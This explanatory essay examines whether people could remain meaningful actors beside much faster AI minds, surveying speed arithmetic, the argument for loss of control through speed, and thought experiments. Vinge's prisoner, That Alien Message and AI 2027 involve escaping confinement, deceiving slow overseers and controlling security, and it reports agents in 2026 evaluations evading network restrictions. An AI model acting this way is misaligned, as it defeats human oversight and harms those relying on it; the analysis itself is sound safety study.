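# The speed gap between human and AI thinking, and whether people could still matter beside much faster systems

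## What it means to think faster, and what it takes to remain an actor

The speed gap between human and AI thinking is the difference between how much thinking a person and an AI system get done in the same amount of time. Electronic components switch far faster than nerve cells, so an AI system that could do what a human mind does might do it hundreds or thousands of times faster. Some writers on AI risk conclude that people would become onlookers, because events would begin and end before anyone could form a view of them. *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb power*, for instance, compares the person in charge to a chief executive who lives at one fiftieth of the company's speed. Alternatively, people could remain meaningful actors, meaning that their choices, made for reasons, would still change important outcomes. Which is more likely depends a good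 deal on what "faster" means.

### Measuring speed

The speed factor, k, is the number of times faster than a human a system does the same thinking. At k = 100 it does 100 hours of human thinking in one hour. Calendar time is time on the clock, and subjective time is the amount of thinking a mind gets done in it, in human-equivalent hours:

subjective time = k × calendar time

The word "subjective" here does not imply that the system experiences anything. Robin Hanson used a similar measure in *The Age of Em* (2016), his book about a society of software emulations of human brains, or "ems". A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and a milli-em at one thousandth of human speed.

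| Speed factor | A quarter-second human reaction lasts | A day holds | A week holds | A year holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 50 | 12.5 seconds | 50 days | about a year (350 days) | 50 years |
| k = 10,000 | about 42 minutes | about 27 years | about 190 years | 10,000 years |
| k = 1 million | about 3 days | about 2,700 years | about 19,000 years | 1 million years |
| k = 10 million | about 29 days | about 27,000 years | about 190,000 years | 10 million years |

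The table counts thinking around the clock. A week at k = 50 gives 8,400 hours of thinking, or about four years of full-time work at roughly 2,000 hours a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's illustrations in *Superintelligence* (2014), which Milan (2024) quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, fit the same arithmetic. Bostrom's emulation at k = 10,000 reads a book in a few seconds, and three seconds at that speed equal a little over eight hours. At k = 1 million, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day, and eight hours at that speed equal about 913 years. The figure of ten million is instead a ratio between the speeds of electronic components and neurons, and a mind built from fast parts need not think faster by the same factor.

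Being faster matters only relative to something that has not sped up. Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has written on the ethics of fast computing, starts his paper *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018) from the observation that if everything accelerated equally, nothing would change. Similarly, if a regulator and the process it regulates both double their speed, the regulator controls the process exactly as well as before.

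### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much smarter, so it can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot, just as people can do work that chimpanzees cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, illustrates the three forms with a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

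A faster mind differs from more minds when a task is hard to divide. Sandberg's example of an easy task to divide is adding a list of numbers. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to sum 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, all the pairs of numbers can be added at once, then all the pairs of results, and the job takes ten rounds. Extra processors don't help with calculating the paths of three bodies that pull on one another, because each step needs the result of the step before. Progress on such a problem depends on serial speed, which is how fast these dependent steps can follow one another. Throughput is the total work done per unit of time. A hundred people and one system at k = 100 have the same throughput, a hundred hours of thinking per hour, but on a strictly serial problem the hundred people finish no sooner than one of them would alone.

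Response time, the delay between an event and a party's first effective reaction to it, is another separate quantity. Large organisations do a great deal of thinking and still respond slowly. The reading-group notes give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from the retailer Target. An employee may try to stop the thief at ordinary human speed, but the company does no new thinking in the moment. Any thinking it did about theft went into procedures and incentives months or years earlier.

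Running emulations faster also leaves less computing power for running more of them. An emulation that runs twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but about the same memory, according to *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a post from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Leaving memory aside, the owner of hardware that can run one emulation at k = 100 could instead run about a hundred at k = 1, or choose a mixture in between.

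Higher-quality thinking is harder to get through speed. Bostrom supposes that some problems need kinds of understanding that neither a fast human-level mind nor a crowd of them could reach directly. They might reach it indirectly, because each form of superintelligence could in time build the others, and a fast mind has a great deal of subjective time. Conclusions about speed alone therefore hold only until the fast system uses that time to increase its numbers or ability.

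Writers on AI often don't separate these advantages. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) describes superintelligent systems that could operate hundreds of times faster than people, take in vastly more data, hold far more in mind at once and form larger and more effective groups. Such systems might well displace people, but we can't tell from this description how much of the displacement would be due to speed.

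### The argument from speed

Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart wrote out the case in numbered steps in 2024, in AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). In substance it runs:

1. Advances in AI may bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society.
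2. People need time to make choices that are better than random, so faster change leaves them with less control. Control here includes spotting problems while they are small, foreseeing them, correcting course and understanding a situation before responding to it.
3. Events could become so fast that human involvement in them is negligible.
4. If people have no continuing part in choosing the future, the future is likely to be bad by human lights.

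The page compares this to a car's stopping distance, which is how far the car travels while the driver reacts plus how far it travels while braking. Perfect brakes would eliminate only the braking distance.

Sandberg's account of feedback explains why step 2 is plausible and why the loss may be abrupt. A regulator keeps a process stable if it can track the process's state and work out corrections quickly enough. A helmsman who reacts a little late oversteers, and the boat sways from side to side. If the delay is too long, the regulator loses track of the process altogether, and its corrections, based on old information, can do more harm than having no regulator. A supervisor who copes well at one speed may therefore fail badly at a speed not much higher.

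*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses two inequalities to show that getting from step 2 to step 3 takes more than a comparison of speeds. Let τ_AI be the usual interval between deployments of consequential new AI capabilities, and τ_response the time people need to assess such a change and put an adequate safeguard in place. If τ_AI < τ_response, changes arrive faster than people can respond to them. But people fall further and further behind only if capability grows faster than control, dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt, and these growth rates also depend on how large each change is and how much each safeguard achieves. For example, one thorough response a year can offset twelve small monthly changes, leaving the gap no wider at the end of the year than at the start.

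AI Impacts notes that "speed" in the argument can mean four things:

- AI systems act much faster than the people whose activity they replace.
- Developers produce new AI systems much faster than earlier inventors produced technologies of similar impact.
- AI systems produce other technologies, such as weapons, much faster than people did.
- Technology changes society much faster than before.

The speed gap between human and AI thinking concerns how fast AI systems act, while the other three senses concern the pace of history. Those three could all hold in a world where every AI system thought at human speed, provided there were enough of them. Conversely, systems could act at k = 1,000 in a world where a new model appeared once a decade. The remedies also differ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers slowing AI development down, or starting the rapid phase earlier so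 that it stretches over a longer period, to give institutions time to react. Neither measure would give a supervisor more time to intervene in the actions of a system already running at k = 50.

Few people seem to have defended the argument from speed on its own. *Request for AI risk quotes, especially around speed, large impacts and black boxes*, written while the AI Impacts list was in preparation, included loss of control through speed among the arguments for which the list's compilers were struggling to find proponents. The published version, AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, names one sympathetic writer, Joe Carlsmith. The wiki page quotes a passage of his about how little calendar time might separate the first warning signs from highly capable AI agents, which concerns the pace of development. AI Impacts treats fast action as a form of another argument, that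 people lose control because AI systems are superior to them. That classification is reasonable, but it makes it easy to attribute to speed effects that come from better judgement.

AI Impacts lists general objections to different steps of the argument. The objection to step 1 is that AI may not accelerate progress much more than other classes of technology do. This is a weak objection to the concern about fast action, since a system can act quickly whatever its effect on overall progress. The objections to steps 2 and 3 are that AI may also speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, and that the pace at which people can take part is not fixed. Two further objections apply to the whole argument. One is that the destruction of humanity would be so rare an event that the burden of proof should be high. The other is that the same reasoning would count against a wide range of technologies,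 including ones that hardly seem worth worrying about.

The most radical objection, which targets step 4, is that intentional steering may not play a large role in whether civilisations survive. If humanity has survived mostly without anyone steering it, losing the ability to steer does little harm. The historical claim may be right, but it supports the objection less than it appears to, because events still resulted from countless choices by people who wanted to live and prosper, even when nobody steered the whole. Under step 3, those choices would stop mattering too. The objection is also only about survival, and many lesser outcomes, such as whether a hospital treats a patient or a bank fails, do depend on somebody's decision.

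Sandberg adds a reason to doubt that moving faster is always more dangerous. Some risks, such as nuclear war, build up for as long as a dangerous situation lasts, so getting through it quickly reduces them. Others come from a single step, such as creating superintelligent AI, and more time to prepare reduces those.

### Five tests of a meaningful actor

Step 3 treats human involvement as a single quantity that shrinks as events speed up. Involvement has several parts, though, and only some of them depend on quick reactions. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control as the capacity of identifiable people and institutions to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and interrupt the action while that can still alter the outcome. Exercising it takes information, authority, independence and time. Someone who lacks control in this sense may still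 be able to bargain, so a test of whether people matter has to cover leverage as well. Five questions result:

1. Noticing: does the person learn of an event while it still matters?
2. Understanding: does the person grasp enough of what is going on to prefer one course for a reason?
3. Intervening in time: can the person's action take effect before the outcome is settled?
4. Leverage: can the person withhold something another party needs, or impose a cost on it?
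5. Recognised authority: do courts, banks, colleagues and the operators of machines treat the person's decision as one that counts?

People can notice what an AI system is doing and still fail to understand it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had seen some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, so slow human reflexes did not cause the two-month delay.

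People can likewise keep their authority after losing the ability to use it. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how frontier AI changes security risks in critical infrastructure, describes a "speed-oversight gap" in which systems act faster than people can monitor or approve, so people have less control in practice than they formally hold. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis that applies methods from safety engineering, a controller who is too slow to react may be able to use an understanding of the system to predict what it will do and act on that instead, although predictions about a complex, fast AI system may be poor. The same analysis notes that when the system is working against its controller, their relative speed in observing, deciding and acting helps determine which prevails.

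A woman who owns a fund whose software trades shares fails the test of intervening in time on any single trade. Sandberg dates trades in under 10 milliseconds to about 2010, and at that speed the software can make 25 trades in a row in the quarter of a second she needs to react to anything. She can pass all the other tests. She learns from a report each evening what the fund gained or lost, and she can work out that the strategy does badly when prices jump at the opening of the market. The software cannot trade without her money, and her broker and the courts will act on her signature.

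How useful those four are to her depends on what can happen before she uses them. Suppose the fund holds $100 million. If it can lose at most $1 million an hour, and she reads the report after an eight-hour trading day, she still has at least $92 million to withdraw. If it can lose $1 million a second, the capital and her leverage can be gone in 100 seconds, though each trade may take as long as before. Whether she can intervene in time therefore depends on whether she is trying to stop a single trade, limit a day's losses or save the fund. Loss limits that she sets in advance can change the answer for the last two without making her any faster.

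## Thought experiments about minds that run at different speeds

The fund owner's trading software is fast, but it has no plans of its own. Nobody has yet watched two human-level minds run at very different speeds, so writers have mostly relied on thought experiments to work out what a fast party with plans might do to a slow one. A thought experiment can show that an outcome is possible and expose a premise the conclusion depends on, but it can't show how likely the outcome is, because the author picks the details. One way to test a thought experiment is to remove its premises one at a time and see whether the conclusion still follows.

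### A prisoner and a dog

Eric Drexler, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology, argued that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely. In *Technological Singularity*, the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) replied by asking the reader to imagine being locked at home with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner would find a way to escape over a period of years in the prisoner's time.

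Ten years for this prisoner take a little over five minutes outside, so the keepers have no chance to notice a plan forming. The case isolates speed better than most, because the prisoner is no cleverer than the reader and has no helpers. But Vinge also assumes that the prisoner wants to leave and can find a way out by thinking. The escape depends mostly on the second assumption. If the only exit is a steel door that nobody will open, a thousand years of thought are no better than one. If the prisoner has to persuade a keeper, the keeper's slowness hampers the prisoner too. A keeper who takes ten seconds to read and answer a message keeps the prisoner waiting nearly four months, so ten years allow only about thirty replies. The keepers also built the house before the prisoner began to think, and could have spent years on the lock.

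The story therefore gives a good reason not to rely on watching the prisoner. Vinge's stronger conclusion, that confinement is "intrinsically impractical", also requires every usable prison to have a flaw that a human-level mind could find from inside.

Vinge called an advantage in speed alone "weak superhumanity" and thought it less important than strong superhumanity, which would involve more than faster thinking. He asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, run at very high speed, would produce any human insight. (At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take under nine hours.) Presumably they wouldn't, because speed only lets a mind do more of what it can already do. A fast human mind might not get stuck in the same way, because people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build tools that help them think.

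Vinge suggested a different limit for human-like minds. A mind whose capacity stayed the same would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop" than a person. A mind running a million times faster than a human would live through three thousand years in just over a day. Vinge estimated that a weakly superhuman being would burn out after a few weeks of outside time. A community of fast minds that kept adding new members might last longer, but its advantage would come partly from the number of minds.

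### Half a billion years in three days

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) puts all of humanity in the prisoner's position. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that encodes a picture. A new frame arrives every ten years. People work out the physics of the senders' world from a handful of frames and become fairly sure that their own universe is a simulation on the senders' computer. The aliens are slow and not very bright. Humans study their psychology, pretend to be stupid, persuade them to grant internet access and break into their servers. The humans then pay an unsuspecting alien to mix some vials, which produce microscopic machines under human control. All this takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

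Those figures imply a speed factor of about 60 billion, roughly six thousand times the ten-million-fold ratio between electronic components and neurons. The humans are also smarter, as the aliens' Einsteins may be equivalent to human undergraduates, and the story's last line attributes the aliens' failure to understand what was happening to both advantages. Yudkowsky's stated moral is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently, and that a superintelligence with a webcam might think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. This moral is not about speed or escape, but speed matters in the story because it gives a civilisation ten years to study each frame.

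The escape also requires a crew of nine geniuses at a time to keep a secret plan going for nearly as long as complex animals have existed on the real Earth, without any human faction warning the aliens. The aliens must também grant internet access after half an hour and not monitor what happens next. Readers have also objected that the humans have a universe's worth of matter for computers and experiments, whereas an AI system has only the hardware its owners supply, and that those owners would have dealt with many weaker systems first. These objections weaken the story as a forecast about AI, but not its point that a careful reader can get far more out of a message than the sender expects.

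Yudkowsky accounts for the slowness of the physical world. The humans take thirty alien minutes to win internet access and five to explore the network, which leaves nearly all of the three days for everything else, including laboratory work and mail. At this speed factor, they wait about 170 million years for a one-day delivery, and they can do things "at a reasonable speed" only once the machines exist.

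### Watching people stand still

Bostrom's version, in the passage that Milan quotes, is peaceful. A mind running at 10,000 times human speed (k = 10,000) watches a friend drop a teacup. The cup sinks towards the carpet over several hours, long enough to order a replacement, read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. Several hours is too long for an ordinary drop. A cup dropped from table height falls for about 0.4 seconds, which is a little over an hour for this mind. A fall of three subjective hours would have to start nearly six metres up.

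In Bostrom's example, the fast mind can order a new cup before the old one lands, but if the new one comes the next day, the mind waits 27 subjective years. It could catch the falling cup only if it had a hand nearby, because thinking faster does not make the hand move faster. The example shows that a fast mind could have ample time to deliberate about an event that is more than half over before a person reacts, but it leaves open how much the mind could do about that event.

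In 2022 the AI researcher Andrew Critch used a similar picture to explain the risk of human extinction. He had found that people asked him for a single story of how AI goes wrong, thought of a way to prevent it, and stopped worrying. So he began showing them a slow-motion video, filmed as a train comes to a stop, in which people hardly move. He asked them to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decided and acted ten million times faster than people. To such systems humans would be like plants or rocks, and easy to take apart for biofuel or carbon atoms. Critch concluded that a digital civilisation could show humans as little regard as human civilisation shows plants and insects, and could quickly reach a point where no humans were left.

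Critch said he had tried the plant comparison on around 30 people, about half of whom saw the video. All of them seemed to him more thoughtful afterward, and those who had seen the video seemed to spend considerably longer thinking up their own ideas of what could go wrong. These are one man's impressions of how persuasive the argument is, and they have no bearing on whether it is sound. Critch also granted that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger.

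The video also shows a much smaller slowdown than the accompanying text describes. One commenter calculated that it slows people down about 26 times, because it was filmed at 1,300 frames per second and played back at 50. At a slowdown of ten million times, one second would last nearly four months.

The comparison with plants involves indifference as well as a difference in speed. People clear forests for reasons other than the slowness of trees. They kill billions of chickens every year, even though chickens move at about the same pace as people, while the law protects some ancient trees. How one party treats another depends on what it wants and values, which their relative speed does not determine.

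### Does fast thought mean fast action?

Critch's wording covers both decisions and actions, and several commenters objected that it conflates fast thought with fast action. A drone controlled by a mind at k = 100 still flies at a drone's normal speed. The energy needed to move an object rises with the square of its speed, so flying the drone 100 times faster would take at least 10,000 times the energy. Motors are hard to control below a certain time scale, and the speed of light limits how quickly a signal can cross the world. The leading critic asked for at least one concrete example of an attack that people could not carry out but a system could because it processes information faster.

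One reply was that a fast mind can use many slow channels at once. It could talk to thousands of people, give each its full attention, check facts before every sentence and hang up on anyone who wasn't persuaded. It could also earn money from a thousand remote jobs, set up companies and hire staff for physical work. This answers the objection because no single listener has to think faster. But the plan uses speed to do the work of many people, and a thousand well-coordinated human fraudsters could attempt much the same thing. The critic accepted that the system would have a very large advantage at this, but thought the plan still depended on too many people to be a convincing route to catastrophe.

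Another commenter argued that the delays would not last, because systems that manage without slow human hands, and people who delegate more to machines, would outcompete the rest. This argument is stronger for the long run than for the start, because it depends on competition and on robots good enough to replace human hands.

The same commenter compared the situation to a war or a business rivalry in which one side gets only four days a year, roughly what k = 100 would imply. Not even perfect secrecy would make up for that. But an army with four days a year loses marching time as well as thinking time, so the comparison assumes that the side that thinks faster also acts faster, which was the point in dispute. In a fairer version, both armies could march all year, but one would have only four days to plan.

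Another reply was that a system can act quickly without running all of its thinking at high speed. Flies are far simpler than people but can dodge human hands because their reactions are quicker. A slower planner could likewise work out responses in advance and build them into a small, fast program for the moments when response time matters.

### A society divided by speed

*The Age of Em*, by the economist Robin Hanson, is the most developed picture of fast and slow minds living side by side. Hanson assumes that emulations of human brains, or "ems", are cheap to make, and applies standard economics and social science to the result. In the book's *Introduction*, he estimates that em speeds range from roughly a million times slower than humans to a million times faster, with the typical em running a thousand times faster. The era may last only a year or two by the calendar, though it seems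 like millennia to a typical em.

Hanson expects ems to clump into speed classes, each about eight times faster than the one below it and with its own culture. Faster ems have higher status. Bosses run faster than other workers, which lets each of them coordinate more people. Fast ems also react to news first and coordinate more easily in contests with slow ones. One vote per em would work badly in such a society, so he suggests weighting votes by speed. If the same rule applied to humans, a human's vote would count for a thousandth of a typical em's. Speed also has drawbacks. Kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delays, and travel to other planets takes far too long to be worthwhile for them.

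In Robin Hanson's scenario, humans can no longer earn wages. They live mostly on investments in an economy that doubles every month or so, so their total wealth grows quickly while their share of the world's wealth falls. Ems (emulated human minds) are grateful to them but don't respect them. Hanson adds in MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* that ems gather in a few dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

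Hanson does not infer human extinction from a thousandfold speed gap, because ems are copies of people, with human feelings and social ties to humans, and because he thinks the institutions that keep peace among ems may protect humans too. His scenario is a counterexample to the idea that minds with a large enough speed advantage must eliminate slower ones. But the humans in it are hardly meaningful actors. Suppose a retired woman reads her investment statement every three months. Between statements, the economy doubles about three times and a typical em experiences 250 years. She has recognised authority over her shares, but little hope of understanding what the companies are doing.

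The economist Bryan Caplan objected, in an exchange on Econlib (2016), that high speed undermines even this modest security. If each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, he calculated, the chance per human year is around 40%. In general the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

where n is the number of em generations in a year, and it reaches 40% at n ≈ 100. At k = 1,000 that would mean generations of only ten subjective years. With 25-year generations n is 40 and the risk is about 18%, which is still alarming.

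Caplan's calculation assumes that every generation poses the same risk. If respect for human property became more entrenched with age, later generations would pose less of a threat. Still, his objection identifies an effect of speed that does not depend on superior ability. An arrangement that decays in subjective time decays k times faster in calendar time. Hanson replied that he had meant to offer less reassurance than Caplan supposed, and that he could say little about what would follow the year or two of the em era. His forecast does not seem to come from wishful thinking about humans. When he scored possible futures in another exchange on Econlib (2016), he gave reaching the em stage a 5, and the extinction of biological humans a year later a 4.9.

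### When events speed up and people don't

Other thought experiments speed up history but not human deliberation. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine all the developments of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the first bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote his brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations and believed that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

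Since a uniform speed-up would change nothing, MacAskill and Moorhouse add a version in which history keeps its usual dates but everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is a cleaner test because it reduces only thinking time, whereas in the first version the ships bound for Cuba also sail ten times faster. In the real Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had days to think partly because ships needed days to arrive and crews needed time to finish the missile sites. Faster thinking in Moscow would not have shortened either by much.

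Both versions depend on the premise that rapid technological change brings hard decisions in quick succession, and neither includes an enemy with superior abilities. Robert Kennedy's remark is one participant's opinion about something that didn't happen, but it supports the idea that a shortage of time makes decisions worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't argue that accelerated progress would be worse overall, and they expect AI advisers to make up some of the lost time.

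*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that first runs 200,000 copies of a system called Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Because of bottlenecks, overall algorithmic progress speeds up only about fourfold. By September 2027 the company has 300,000 copies of a successor, Agent-4, which think about 50 times faster than people, and among them "a year passes every week". Before then, human researchers were already finding that the AI systems had tested their ideas three weeks earlier. Now they can barely follow the work, and their role resembles that of a board of directors.

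Agent-4's speed explains why the researchers can't keep up, but most of the danger comes from its ability, its conflicting goals and its control of the company's cybersecurity. A single copy running at human speed is better at AI research than any person, and at k = 1 the company would still face 300,000 brilliant opponents. If Agent-4 were just as fast but honest, its overseers could at least ask it for a summary they could trust. The scenario also favours fast thought because, as *My Takeaways From AI 2027* notes, the climb to superintelligence avoids most physical bottlenecks, such as the time it takes to build factories.

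The scenario's outcome also depends on a decision that people make at human speed, so they still matter at that point. After a leak to the press, a committee of company and government representatives must choose whether to stop using Agent-4, and each choice leads to a different ending. The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive and a Chinese rival is two months behind, so the committee has reasons to continue that have little to do with how fast its members react.

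In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares advanced AI to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines 50 million people, all much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Because AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", he writes, "for every cognitive action we can take, this country can take ten." Elsewhere he defines powerful AI as running at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, but warns that the physical world or other software may slow it down. The factor of ten is well short of hundreds, possibly because it allows for such delays.

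Speed matters less than ability in Amodei's imagined country. Fifty million people of ordinary talent thinking ten times faster than normal (k = 10) would do as much thinking as 500 million ordinary people, somewhat more than the population of the European Union, though they would finish any one long chain of reasoning ten times sooner. Governments would take such a country seriously, but they already deal with more populous ones. Fifty million people who each outclassed every Nobel laureate would be alarming even at normal speed (k = 1). Amodei leaves their goals open, and one of the first things he would want to know is whether the country is hostile or shares "our values".

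### Which premises do the work

| Thought experiment | Speed factor | Superior ability? | Access to the outside world | Conflict or indifference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge's prisoner | 1 million | No | A limited data link | The prisoner wants to escape |
| *That Alien Message* | About 60 billion | Yes | Internet access | Secret escape |
| Bostrom's teacup | 10,000 | No | Can order goods | No |
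| Critch's video | 10 million in words, about 26 on screen | Not needed | Unlimited, with actions as fast as thoughts | Indifference |
| *The Age of Em* | Typically 1,000 | Yes, copies of very able people | Full | Mostly no |
| Compressed century | 10, for events | No fast minds | Does not apply | Only among humans |
| *AI 2027* | 30 to 50 | Yes | Runs the company's security | Yes, for Agent-4 |
| Amodei's country | 10, or "hundreds" | Yes | Everything a person can do online | Left open |

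Whenever a fast party defeats or destroys a slow one, the author also assumes that the fast party has conflicting goals or is indifferent to the slow one, and that it can affect the outside world. The fast party doesn't need superior ability, since Vinge's prisoner has none. The slow side may still suffer without any conflict. People in the compressed century make worse decisions, and humans in Hanson's world lose most of their influence while growing richer.

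Hanson's story about retired investors and Critch's story about biofuel both assume an enormous speed gap between humans and much faster minds. If both futures are coherent, the gap alone doesn't determine which of them happens. Judging which is more likely requires knowing what the fast minds want, what laws they live under and how much they can do without human help. Adding detail to either story doesn't provide that evidence, and it can mislead, because a more detailed story is easier to picture but has more ways to be wrong.

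The authors also chose the size of the speed gap, with ratios (k) ranging from 10 to 60 billion. If a keeper takes an hour to consult a colleague, a prisoner has 10 hours to think at k = 10 and 114 years at k = 1 million.

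## How fast people and machines think, and how fast machines could

Many of the larger speed factors in these thought experiments come from comparing how often neurons fire with how fast processors cycle. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a two-gigahertz processor completes two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Writers who assume the brain takes a thousand steps a second get a ratio of one or two million instead. Either ratio would equal the speed factor (k) only if a chip could do the work of a neural firing in a single cycle and never had to wait.

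Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares allow for a much less efficient chip in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), their book on the danger of superintelligent AI. They suppose that a thousand transistor operations, one after another, do the work of one spike in a neuron that fires 100 times a second. At a billion operations a second:

k = 1,000,000,000 ÷ (1,000 × 100) = 10,000

In the book's online supplement, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they add that the figure illustrates what physics permits and does not predict how many operations a full simulation of a neuron would take. The thousand operations cover how a spike's strength changes along its route, but not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. They write that scientists have no consensus on how much computation that takes, though they themselves would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand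 steps in series.

Critics have objected that each spike involves far more computation. This matters less than it seems to, because k depends on serial speed, and a chip with enough circuits can do independent operations at the same time. A complicated neuron therefore mostly makes a fast artificial mind bigger and more expensive. The figure of 10,000 is defensible as a target for a builder with unlimited hardware, but it is a poor guide to the speed of existing AI systems, which don't imitate neurons spike by spike.

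### From clock cycles to tokens

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil worked out how fast the language models of the time could run. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three-quarters of a word in English. To produce a token, the model passes numbers representing the text so far through a stack of layers, which transform them, mostly by multiplying them by large tables of numbers called matrices. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. Each layer depends on the output of the layer below it, and each new pass depends on the token from the previous pass, so most of this work has to happen in sequence.

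Erdil's calculation used the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) that Nvidia makes for AI work:

1. Its clock ticks every 0.7 nanoseconds, but fetching a number takes about 30 ticks from the nearest memory on the chip and 200 to 350 from the next nearest.
2. With these and other delays, even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or more than 6,000 ticks.
3. A multiplication large enough to keep most of the chip busy takes about 100 microseconds.
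4. A typical large model had about 100 layers, with at least two multiplications in sequence in each, or 200 in all.
5. One token therefore took 200 × 100 microseconds, or 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 sequential tokens a second.

Each token therefore took about 28 million clock cycles. The chip could work on many users' requests during the same 20 milliseconds, so the limit of 50 tokens per second applied to each request, not to the chip's total output.

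Erdil concluded that AI models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. He preferred to compare total computation. By one common estimate, the brain performs the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, which he said would be enough to run a leading model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Total computation is a sensible measure of how much thinking gets done, but someone who has to stop a system before it acts needs to know how quickly it can act.

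His limit was also partly economic. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 0.9 milliseconds, which would allow about 1,100 tokens a second. To get near that rate, an operator would have to spread the model over many chips and leave most of their circuits idle. Operators had little reason to pay for that in January 2024.

### Replies to Erdil

An engineer who worked on chips for running AI models replied that Erdil had considered the wrong kind of machine. A GPU reuses its several hundred thousand multiplying circuits for every part of the model, whereas a dedicated machine could give each of a model's 175 billion connections its own circuit. The dedicated machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an Nvidia H100 chip, but the engineer estimated that it could run one to two million times faster than a brain.

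Erdil answered that a chip with enough circuits for a brain-sized network would be more than a kilometre across, so light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer would have split the machine into some 10,000 smaller chips. Each cluster of chips would work on one layer and pass its results along by optical fibre. This keeps the clock speed high, but the travel time still adds to the delay for every token. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because slower, shared hardware earns more per chip. A model from 2024 running at that speed would also have started going wrong sooner.

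Another commenter argued that whenever people have got AI to do a task, it has done it far faster than people can. Erdil thought this grouped together very different speeds. Computers multiply large numbers at least ten billion times faster than people do, whereas a model at 50 tokens a second wrote perhaps 20 words in the time a quick typist wrote one. He also gave a counterexample from 1997, when chess programs on ordinary computers could match the best human players only if they had vastly more time per move. So a machine can be slow when it first reaches human level at a task, even if better hardware and software usually make it fast later.

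Better thinking also tends to take longer. GPT-4 produced each token more slowly than GPT-3.5 but was the better choice for hard problems. A pocket calculator is faster than either but can't solve such problems. It therefore makes sense to measure k only on tasks that both the person and the machine can do, preferably the harder ones.

One reply to Erdil compared the heat given off by brains and processors. The brain gives off about 0.01 watts per cubic centimetre, and the thin working layer of a high-end processor about 1,000. If power is a rough guide to activity, silicon could run the brain's computations much faster in the same space. But a brain-sized block of silicon at that density would give off a megawatt of heat, which would have to be removed.

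### How fast people are

Marc Brysbaert pooled 190 studies in *How many words do we read per minute?* (2019) and estimated the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. That is about 5 tokens a second, which is also the rough figure the newsletter article *AI baked into silicon* gives for a fast reader. People speak at around 150 words a minute, or 3.3 tokens a second. Dhakal and colleagues, in *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), found an average typing speed of 52 words a minute, or a little over one token a second.

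In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister tried to measure all human behaviour in bits per second. A good typist makes ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Zheng and Meister found roughly similar rates in speech, video games and memory contests, although the senses take in around a billion bits a second. By their method, a token of four characters carries about four bits, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second produces about 200 bits a second, about 20 times the human rate.

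This scale measures only a mind's output, which leaves out most of the thinking behind it. A chess player who thinks for ten minutes and then moves a pawn has produced almost no bits. The comparison is fairest for activities such as dictation, where nearly all the work shows in the output.

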